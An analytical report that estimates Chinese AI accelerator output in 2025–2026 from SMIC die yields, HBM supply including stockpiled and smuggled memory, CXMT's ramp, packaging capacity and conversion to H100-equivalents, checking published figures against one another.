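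Large dies made more sense while Huawei could get them from TSMC. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre for a modern high-volume fab. At that density, about half of 665 mm² dies work, giving 41 good dies per wafer. SMIC has more to gain from shrinking the die because its defect density is probably higher. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes joining small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese chip companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

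SMIC makes the two dies on different processes, the 910C on N+2, its established 7 nm process, and the 950 on the newer N+3. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report that SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory examined a Kirin 9030 phone chip made on N+3 and found that its finest metal lines repeat every 32.5 nm, 19% closer together than on N+2. Lines that fine need quadruple patterning, so N+3 very likely has more defects than N+2 did at the same age, though the teardown doesn't give a yield.

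The 950's smaller die has the higher yield as long as N+3's defect density is less than 1.66 times that of N+2, which is the ratio of the two die areas (665/400). Even at equal yields, Huawei would get more working dies per wafer, because a wafer holds 143 of the smaller dies and only 80 of the larger ones. N+3 also fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, so Huawei gave up less circuitry than the drop in area suggests.

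### What counts as a working die

The formulas above count only dies without a flaw. A die can also fail because it is too slow or needs too high a voltage, as Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes. A flawed die may still be worth selling, because an AI die consists largely of many copies of the same processing core, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die at a lower specification. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice, known as salvage or harvesting. Nvidia plans for it. The H100's die has 144 blocks of cores, and the main version for AI servers uses 132.

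Salvaging flawed dies can raise the yield a great deal. Suppose that cores take up 60% (an invented figure) of a 665 mm² die and that a flaw anywhere else is fatal. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, 18% of dies are perfect. If Huawei also accepts dies with one flaw among the cores, it can sell 36%, and if it accepts up to two, it can sell 46%. Reported yields of 18% and 46% could therefore describe the same wafers, depending on whether salvaged dies are counted.

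The higher yield gives the right number of accelerators, but some of them will have fewer working cores than the full design. Multiplying that yield by the full design's performance overstates computing power by counting cores that don't work.

A reported yield may also refer to finished accelerators instead of dies. If 40% of dies work and a manufacturer packages dies in pairs without testing them, only 16% of the pairs will have two good dies. Manufacturers avoid this by testing first. Watson and colleagues assume that only dies known to be good go into a package, so the die yield applies to each die separately.

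### Published yields for Chinese AI dies

Journalists and banks have published yields for Huawei's chips since 2024, usually without giving a die size or saying whether salvaged dies count. In November 2024, TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) put the 910C's yield at 20%. Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year. Huawei wanted to reach 60%, and the improvement had made its Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025).

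The 40% yield figure is ambiguous. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, apply it to the 910C and to SMIC's N+2 process. But the *Financial Times* sentence that Wccftech quotes mentions only Huawei's "latest AI chips" and defines yield as the percentage of functional chips made on its production line. Those "chips" could be dies or finished accelerators. If they include accelerators with TSMC dies, the figure would reveal little about SMIC.

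The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated yields at SMIC at about 30% in a note that, as Wccftech quotes it, discusses the 910A, 910B and 910C together. But TechNode's May 2025 summary of Wccftech's article reported this as the yield of the 910C. Morgan Stanley also estimated 30%, for the 910B at the end of 2025, and expected 70% by 2027. Its figures became public when someone posted a snippet of a report on social media.

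The lowest range, 5% to 20%, comes from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP took the range from two earlier reports and used the midpoint, 12.5%, to compare Chinese and American capacity. It calculated that, before allowing for yield, the United States and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as much advanced logic as China. With yields of 12.5% for China and 60% for the United States, the ratio rose to between 170 and 180. If IFP had used 30% for China, the ratio would have been 70 to 76. IFP put the yield of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a likely 60% to 80%. That figure presumably includes salvaged dies, so the comparison is fair only if the Chinese figures include them too.

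According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the yield was roughly 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, which SMIC makes on N+2. That same month, TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimated a yield of around 20% for N+3 and its planned successor, N+4.

The table uses the Poisson formula to convert each yield into a defect density, with an assumed die area of 665 mm² for the older Ascends and 400 mm² for N+3.

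| Date | Source of the figure | Yield | What it describes | Implied flaws per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | TrendForce | 20% | 910C | 0.24 |
| Feb 2025 | *Financial Times*, via TrendForce | nearly 40% | Huawei's latest AI chips | 0.14 |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, via Wccftech | about 30% | SMIC's yields, in a comment on the 910A, B and C | 0.18 |
| Oct 2025 | IFP | 5–20% | Ascend chips | 0.24–0.45 |
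| End of 2025 (forecast) | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 30% | 910B | 0.18 |
| Dec 2025 | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | about 20% | Cambricon's largest dies | (die size unknown) |
| Dec 2025 | TrendForce | about 20% | N+3 and N+4 processes | 0.40 |
| 2027 (forecast) | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 70% | SMIC's AI dies | 0.05 |

Yield estimates for 2025 run from 5% to 40%, and 20% to 40% is a reasonable range for 910C-size dies made on N+2 that year. A 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies a 72% yield on a phone chip, and a 40% yield implies 83%. Both are plausible for a process that has supplied Huawei's phones since 2023. The 5% estimate implies a 54% yield on a phone chip, which is low for a product that ships in the tens of millions but can't be ruled out.

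Morgan Stanley's forecast of a 70% yield is much harder to believe. SMIC would have to cut its defect density by 70% in two years, to about half the level that Watson and colleagues assume for a modern fab. A forecast that counts salvaged dies, or much smaller ones, would be easier to meet.

TrendForce's 20% yield figure for N+3 matters most for 2026 because the 950 depends on that process, but TrendForce gives no die size. If the figure described a phone-size die, fewer than 1% of 400 mm² dies would work. Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026 would then need over a million wafers for that model alone, more than SMIC's whole advanced capacity. Either the 20% describes large dies, or N+3 has improved a lot since that estimate. If it describes 400 mm² dies, each wafer gives about 29 good ones, well short of the 50 in the example above.

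All of this evidence is second-hand. In October 2025, IFP pointed out that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC, so it was possible that China hadn't yet made Ascend dies in volume. Analysts were debating yields at that point, but no independent laboratory had been able to examine a Chinese-made Ascend die.

### How many advanced wafers carry AI dies

The share of SMIC's advanced wafers used for AI dies should be a separate input to the model, because it depends on commercial and political decisions and can change much faster than SMIC can install machines.

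In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small part of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense. In the die-size example, a wafer gives 321 good phone dies or 14 good 910C dies, so a 910C die has to be worth about 23 phone dies to justify using the wafer for AI. The 950's smaller die has to be worth only about six, so the design change also means Huawei gives up fewer phone dies for each AI die when it moves wafers from phones to AI.

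Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei has no strategic reason to keep making so many phone chips, since Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still have theirs made at TSMC. They also believe Huawei gets its server processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend. If Huawei lost that route, those chips would compete with Ascend for SMIC's wafers.

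But phone chips also have a strategic use, because small, cool dies that sell in large numbers are a good way to learn a difficult process. Epoch AI describes Huawei's plan to stack layers of logic, a technique called LogicFolding, in phone chips first and in Ascend chips only from 2030. At a 70% yield, making 10 million phone chips a year takes about 2,600 wafers a month, and chips with two layers of logic need more silicon. Thirty million ordinary phone chips would use more wafers than Morgan Stanley's estimate for all of SMIC's AI chips in 2025.

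Huawei's rivals also need wafers. Cambricon reportedly aims to ship 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its flagship Siyuan 590 and 690. If each flagship has one die of about 700 mm² and 20% of those dies work, making 300,000 would take about 20,000 wafers over the year, or 1,700 a month. That isn't much compared with SMIC's total, but TrendForce lists Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba and Baidu among the other companies that rely on N+2. The Hua Hong group may eventually meet some of this demand, since STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to it on the government's orders.

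Morgan Stanley put SMIC's AI wafers at 7,000 a month in 2025 and 18,000 by 2027. Patel and colleagues describe a scenario in which Ascend takes up to 20,000. Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to come close to that upper limit by 2027, so the two estimates differ less than the 2025 figure suggests.

Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers a month may itself be a rate for late 2025. Zafar's article gives SMIC's expected revenue from these chips as RMB58.5 million, which is only 1,170 chips at the stated price of RMB50,000 each. The unit should almost certainly be billions, which makes it 1.17 million chips. With 78 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, that takes exactly 50,000 wafers, whereas 7,000 a month for a full year would be 84,000.

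The share of SMIC's capacity that these figures represent depends on whose total the analyst uses. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers a month is 16% of SemiAnalysis's total of 45,000 at the end of 2025, but more than a third of Nikkei's total of fewer than 20,000 for all of China's most advanced chips. SemiAnalysis's scenario would use all of Nikkei's total. Mixing sources can lead to serious errors. For example, applying the 16% share to Nikkei's total gives only about 3,200 wafers, less than half of Morgan Stanley's estimate. It's safer to use a direct wafer count for AI chips, or a share and a total from the same source.

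### Testing a claim about output

Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million 910C-size dies, so output would be below two million even with no defects. At a 30% yield, 480,000 of the dies would work, and at 18%, about 280,000.

They probably meant millions per year. At yields of 30% and 18%, 20,000 wafers a month would give 5.8 million and 3.4 million good dies a year. They also say that SMIC could make more than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. Nine per cent of 60,000 wafers a month holds only 430,000 dies, so that claim also makes sense only as an annual figure. Huawei plans output on a similar scale, up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That would take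 about 5,600 wafers a month at a 30% yield, or about 9,400 at 18%.

The same check also raises a question about Patel and colleagues' claim that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. That takes ten million good dies. SMIC would need 42 good dies per wafer to get them from 20,000 wafers a month, a yield of 52%, higher than any published estimate for 2025. At a 30% yield, it would need about 35,000 wafers a month, more than half the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have by the end of 2026.

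Estimates of SMIC's output of AI dies in 2025 also differ widely. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 large dies from Chinese fabs that year, according to 3DTested. Morgan Stanley's revenue figure implies 1.17 million, and Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies in total. At 80 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, even the highest estimate would require only about 8,700 wafers a month, no more than a fifth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis credits SMIC with. SMIC could therefore have made any of these quantities, and its wafer capacity doesn't show which estimate is right.

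## From logic dies to finished accelerators

Since logic dies weren't scarce in 2025, the number of accelerators that Huawei finished depended on memory and packaging. With packaging losses included, the minimum rule becomes

$$\text{accelerators} = Y_p \times \min\left(\frac{D}{d},\ \frac{H}{h},\ P\right)$$

*D* is the number of good logic dies and *d* the number in each accelerator. *H* and *h* are the corresponding numbers for HBM stacks. *P* is the number of packages that the packaging lines can start, and *Y*ₚ is the packaging yield. In the earlier example, where memory limited the manufacturer to 60 accelerators, an 80% packaging yield would leave it with 48. If each package has eight stacks, the 12 failures also destroy 96 good stacks, so packaging yield matters even when the lines have spare capacity.

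The rule takes the minimum because a finished design fixes how many of each component an accelerator needs. An accelerator designed for eight memory stacks can't use four stacks and an extra logic die instead. Spare dies go into storage, as many of Huawei's TSMC-made dies did. But a designer can change the mix of components for the next model, as Huawei did in 2026.

The scarcest input also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded, HBM ran short instead, and by the second half of 2025 the four companies were using nearly all of the world's HBM supply. Epoch AI estimates that they used only about 12% of advanced logic dies that year. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phone and PC chips, but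 few other companies were buying HBM or advanced packaging.

### From memory wafers to stacks

The HBM calculation resembles the one for logic dies, with an extra yield for stacking:

$$H = \frac{W_m \times N \times Y_d}{L} \times Y_s$$

Here *W*ₘ is the number of DRAM wafers the memory maker devotes to HBM, *N* is the number of DRAM dies on each wafer, and *Y*_d is the share of those dies that work. *L* is the number of layers in a stack, and *Y*ₛ is the share of stacks that survive assembly. The formula leaves out the base die under each stack.

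At an assumed size of 120 mm² per DRAM die, a wafer holds 528 dies, enough for 66 eight-layer stacks or 44 twelve-layer stacks if nothing fails. Taller stacks fail more often because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. If each layer bonds successfully 97% of the time, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69% of twelve-layer ones do. Even SK hynix has this problem. It told investors that using fewer layers per stack was a way to get more stacks from the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

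About 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, meets specifications, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, according to two unnamed sources in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in October 2026. The report defines yield as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, which could cover the whole process or only the DRAM dies before stacking. If the figures cover the whole process, the example wafer gives CXMT 13 to 20 working stacks and SK hynix 46. If CXMT's figure covers only the dies, and 78% of stacks then survive, CXMT gets 10 to 16.

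The last conversion is from stacks to accelerators. Huawei's models differ a good deal in how much memory they need:

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | Layers per stack | DRAM dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 GB |
| 910C | 8 | 8 | 64 | 128 GB |
| 950DT, smaller version | 4 | 8 | 32 | 96 GB |
| 950DT, larger version | 4 | 12 | 48 | 144 GB |

At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei needs ten memory stacks for each finished 910C and five for each finished 950DT. The larger version of the 950DT uses 50% more DRAM dies than the smaller one, although Epoch AI notes that Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both.

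### The foreign stockpile

Until 2026, Huawei's HBM came almost entirely from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks. It sent seven million of those between the announcement of US controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline on 31 December. They put the total from all suppliers and routes at 13 million.

Epoch AI uses this total to work out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It takes each stack as 16 GB and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei then used some of these in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs during late 2024 and 2025. With an 80% packaging yield, those accelerators consumed

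$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4}{0.8} = 1.5 \text{ million} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 6.1 \text{ million stacks}$$

That leaves 2.8 million stacks, which at the same yield are enough for

$$\frac{2{,}800{,}000 \times 0.8}{8} = 280{,}000 \text{ more 910Cs}$$

This estimate is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would support 150,000 910Cs, and if it got 90%, 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect. If both were 70%, the remainder would support only about 36,000 accelerators, and if both were 90%, 556,000.

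Neither 80% figure comes from a disclosure. The 13 million figure and the numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs are also estimates. The best-supported inputs are the amount of memory in each model, which is in Huawei's specifications, and the presence of Korean HBM in the 910C, which a teardown found.

Some smuggled memory may also be counted twice. Epoch AI treats the 13 million stacks as purchases made before the controls and adds memory smuggled in 2025 separately. But the total in Patel and colleagues' report dates from September 2025 and includes "other providers and methods of shipment", which could cover some of the same memory. If all 1.6 million stacks that didn't come directly from Samsung belonged in the smuggling estimate, the stockpile would support about 130,000 fewer 910Cs.

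### Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, which it builds up from four sources of memory:

| Memory | Model | Accelerators | Main basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported shipping plan |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | The stockpile calculation, plus 150,000 for smuggling |
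| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | Forecasts of CXMT's wafers, with assumed yields and shares |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue, divided by an assumed price |

About a third of these accelerators, 510,000, use foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so most of that output can't be repeated in 2027 without more smuggling.

Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is only a weak check, since half of that total also comes from a reported Huawei plan. Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the binding constraint. If logic or packaging runs out first, its figures for domestic output are upper limits.

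Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from HBM bound for China. Epoch AI counts revenue above the normal level as smuggled HBM, converts it to memory capacity at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the total to Huawei. The filings don't show what the distributors sold or where it went. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025.

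The estimate depends heavily on the price of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the distributors had charged $4,000 throughout 2026, the revenue that Epoch AI converts into 80,000 accelerators would correspond to only about 7,000. That figure is too low, because the broker quoted a price at the end of the smuggling chain and prices rose during the year. But some of the distributors' extra revenue probably reflects higher prices rather than more memory.

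Yield losses also reduce the supply of smuggled HBM. In the route Stan describes, packaging firms outside mainland China attach Samsung and SK hynix memory to processors too weak for data centre use. Exporters can then ship the package under the processor's export code. Workshops in China melt the solder to remove the memory, which cracks or warps many stacks. Nobody has published a failure rate or a shipment volume.

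The flow could still be larger than Epoch AI estimates. According to the same report, Huawei told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and asked some to find the HBM themselves. Huawei probably wouldn't plan a flagship around foreign memory if it expected to get enough for only 80,000 accelerators a year.

### How the 950PR changed the constraint

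In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The lower figure is two million stacks divided by the eight in each 910C, so it leaves no room for packaging failures. At an 80% packaging yield, the same stacks would support 200,000. Their figure of over five million 910Cs assumed that memory would not limit production. They concluded that Huawei couldn't make even one million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM.

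There was some good evidence that memory was the bottleneck. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. It would be odd to use bargaining power on an input that wasn't scarce.

Patel and colleagues also considered whether Huawei could use slower and more plentiful memory, such as the LPDDR found in phones, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale. Huawei seems to have taken roughly this approach with the 950PR, accepting lower bandwidth.

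Sources disagree about what type of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei has described its own memory designs as HBM, and Tom's Hardware reports that a card built on the 950PR carries 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR because its bandwidth is low and because, in a purported photograph of the chip, it sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Supply figures support Epoch AI's view. At 128 GB each, 750,000 950PRs would need 96 million GB, or six million of the stockpiled stacks, and only about 2.8 million were left. Unless Huawei had a large hidden source of HBM, it either used another type of memory or won't ship anywhere near 750,000 chips.

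LPDDR is a much looser constraint. Even if a DRAM wafer yields only 500 good dies of 2 GB each, which is probably pessimistic, the 950PRs would need 96,000 wafers for the year, about a third of what CXMT's three fabs can process in a month. Logic dies or packaging therefore limit 950PR output.

Logic die production should be sufficient for Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s of both kinds. Those chips contain 2.14 million compute dies, and SMIC would have to make about 2.7 million to allow for packaging losses. At 29 to 50 good dies per wafer, that requires 4,500 to 7,700 wafers a month, well within most estimates of SMIC's capacity. However, both die counts are well above the 1.6 million that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026.

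Huawei also cut the number of HBM stacks per accelerator, from eight in the 910C to four in the 950DT. At an 80% packaging yield, Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory would use about 1.2 million stacks. Its assumptions about Huawei's share imply that Chinese companies made about 1.55 million stacks altogether. That is fewer than the two million that SemiAnalysis forecast, but it supports about as many accelerators.

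The forecast's arithmetic may have been right for the 910C, but the 910C was the wrong product to base it on. On Epoch AI's figures, 990,000 of the 2026 accelerators use memory that could come from China, and three-quarters of those accelerators contain no HBM. The 990,000 total is just under the million that Patel and colleagues ruled out.

### CXMT's ramp

Epoch AI takes its forecast of CXMT's HBM production from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together, these two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of accelerators with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

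The 240,000 figure requires a yield of about 24%, which looks reasonable because CXMT's reported HBM3E yield is 20% to 30%. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers, and a quarter of that is 90,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output plus everything from XMC, a smaller manufacturer that it assumes makes a tenth as much, so Huawei's share comes from about 76,500 wafers. Getting 1.2 million stacks from them takes almost 16 per wafer, or 24% of the 66 in the earlier example.

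The timing is much more doubtful. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had supplied Huawei with samples of HBM3, the previous generation, and expected only limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Given a five-month lag, that memory would reach finished accelerators in spring 2027 at the earliest. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production.

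UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports that Huawei's 950DT entered large-scale use in August 2026, first on Huawei's own cloud. But Xu said recently that large systems using the chip were still being tested and would ship in volume at the end of the year or early in 2027. Some companies that ordered in the past two months face a wait until the second half of 2027. The chips already in use could contain early CXMT memory or smuggled stacks, and Huawei doesn't say which. A figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 therefore looks too high.

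Even a short delay matters because the planned ramp is steep. If CXMT reached 30,000 wafers a month at yields of 20% to 30%, it would make roughly 400,000 to 600,000 stacks a month. That is enough for 80,000 to 120,000 950DTs a month if no stacks went to other Chinese chip designers. Three months of that output would match or exceed Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM in all of 2026.

CXMT also needs the equipment to turn memory wafers into stacks. Its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is due by the end of 2026, and Tom's Hardware puts its capacity at about 30,000 units a month. That figure matches SemiAnalysis's forecast, which suggests that the units are wafers. If they were finished stacks, the plant would supply enough for only 6,000 950DTs a month. CXMT could reach mass production of HBM3E in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

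### Packaging capacity

Packaging firms usually measure advanced packaging in wafers as well, because one wafer holds several interposers side by side:

$$\text{accelerators} = \text{packaging wafers} \times \text{packages per wafer} \times Y_p$$

The number of packages per wafer falls quickly as packages grow. Epoch AI reports that TSMC's largest CoWoS packages will grow from 5.5 times the size of the biggest printable die in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer can hold at most 15, 8 and 5 packages of those sizes, respectively. Even if TSMC doubled the number of wafers it packages between 2026 and 2028, it could still produce fewer of its largest packages in 2028 than in 2026.

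Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes year-end figures for TSMC's packaging capacity from industry reports: 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. It interpolates linearly between these figures and sums the monthly capacity. Comparing supply with what US designers' accelerators must have used, including failed packages, shows which input was short. Analysts can also use the number of packaging wafers a company has booked to estimate how many accelerators it will get.

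Projections of future output depend on capacity figures that vary a lot. The straight-line method gives TSMC about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026. Newer reports give higher capacity for that year, at over 106,000 wafers a month in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* and over 130,000 in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*. For 2027, the Tom's Hardware figure is the higher of the two, at 227,000 a month compared with 200,000.

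The number of packages per wafer is no more certain. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* cites a DIGITIMES forecast of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, 85.8% of them packaged by TSMC. The forecast puts total demand at 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. That is about ten accelerators per wafer. Some of the wafers will carry server processors instead, so the real number for accelerators is somewhat higher.

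Estimates of Nvidia's 2026 output differ by more than two million accelerators. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected the company to need about 595,000 packaging wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). A later DIGITIMES report, described by Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, put its bookings at 800,000 to 850,000. At ten accelerators per wafer, the first figure gives about six million accelerators and the second at least eight million. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million, starting from Nvidia's share of the world's HBM. Nvidia may have booked more packaging than its memory supply can fill, or its packages may be larger than average, so that fewer fit on each wafer. At seven per wafer, the bookings would roughly match Epoch AI's estimate.

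Zuhair reports that the bookings amount to more than half of TSMC's capacity. That share is consistent only with the higher capacity estimates, because the bookings would be about 80% of the million wafers estimated with Epoch AI's method.

A shortage of testers can also limit the output of finished accelerators, even when a line has enough packaging machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

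Much less public information is available about Chinese packaging. The main packager of Ascend chips is SJ Semiconductor, the only company in mainland China that mass-produces packages with silicon interposers. UDN puts its share of the world market for this type of packaging at about 8%. If that share referred to wafers, and the market were about a million wafers a year, the company would process around 80,000 a year. Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators would take about 1.9 million package starts, or 23 per wafer if SJ Semiconductor handled them all. That is more than twice the average in DIGITIMES's forecast for TSMC. Huawei's packages contain less silicon than Nvidia's, and the 950PR may need only a small interposer or none, so 23 isn't impossible. But such a high figure suggests that packaging capacity could be nearly as scarce as memory.

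SJ Semiconductor's accounts show that its revenue from packaging several dies together grew by only 2.61% in the first half of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates a near doubling of Huawei's production over the year. Lower prices, simpler packages for the 950PR, a late surge in production or Huawei's use of other packagers could explain the difference. Huawei's output may also have grown more slowly than Epoch AI estimates.

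Chinese packaging companies are expanding. Li (2026) reports in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* that AI demand is shifting the bottleneck towards advanced packaging and testing. SJ Semiconductor began building two plants in May and June 2026, at a planned cost of almost 20 billion yuan. Such plants take two to three years to build, and UDN expects much of the industry's new capacity to arrive around 2028.

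## Restating accelerators in H100-equivalents

A count of accelerators doesn't show how much computing power they provide. Nvidia's B300, its most powerful accelerator of 2025, does several times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's 910C. Analysts therefore convert each model into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e):

$$\text{H100e} = \text{accelerators} \times \frac{\text{accelerator's peak rate}}{\text{H100's peak rate}}$$

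Analysts convert each accelerator model to H100-equivalents and add up the results. Epoch AI uses the H100 because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because most readers understand a number of H100s more easily than a total in operations per second. The conversion requires one peak rate for each model, but manufacturers publish several.

### Number formats and sparse ratings

A neural network's numbers can be stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, with more bits giving more precision. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can process more of them per second. According to Nvidia's figures in Tirumala and Wong (2024), one block of cores in the H100's generation performs 2,048 multiplications per clock cycle at 16 bits and 4,096 at 8 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but the next generation, Blackwell, has one that runs at twice Blackwell's 8-bit rate.

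The number format that matters most has changed over time. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025, and partly on to 8-bit. Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates because it believes that the major laboratories now train with 8-bit numbers and that inference (running a finished model) commonly uses them too. Four-bit numbers are harder to use because they cover a narrow range and lose precision.

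Datasheets also give "sparse" ratings, which assume that many of a model's numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them. Most analysts use the "dense" rating, which assumes no skipping. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists sparse ratings of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. In another version with rounded figures, Nvidia (2024) states that the ratings are half as high without sparsity. The dense ratings are therefore 989 at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits.

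The H100's dense 16-bit rate is 989 teraflops, but the 16-bit line of its datasheet lists the sparse rate, 1,979. The two are easy to confuse because 1,979 is also the dense 8-bit rate. The 910C is usually rated at 800 teraflops at 16-bit, which is 0.81 H100e when divided by 989 but only 0.40 when divided by 1,979.

The H100e is based on the SXM version of the H100. The version on a standard plug-in card is slower, with a dense 8-bit rate of 1,513 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 0.76 H100e.

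### Total processing performance

US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8, both about 15,800. In October 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier criteria for AI chips with a control that uses TPP. The rule counts dense operations and uses the format that gives the highest TPP. In 2025, the threshold for chips with high performance density was 1,600, and IFP notes that the H100 exceeds it almost tenfold. TPP can be added up across a shipment, and the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, direct exporters to do this in their licence applications.

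TPP multiplies a chip's rate by the number of bits, so if the rate doubles each time the number of bits halves, as is usual, TPP is the same in every format. For such a chip, TPP and the 8-bit method give the same number of H100e, and Epoch AI says the choice makes no difference in most cases. The B300 is an important exception.

### Converting Huawei's accelerators

Sources differ slightly on the 910C's 16-bit rate. The usual figure is 800 TFLOP/s, SemiAnalysis gives 780, and *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 752. These figures make the 910C worth 0.76 to 0.81 H100e. Ratings for variants of the older 910B range more widely, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

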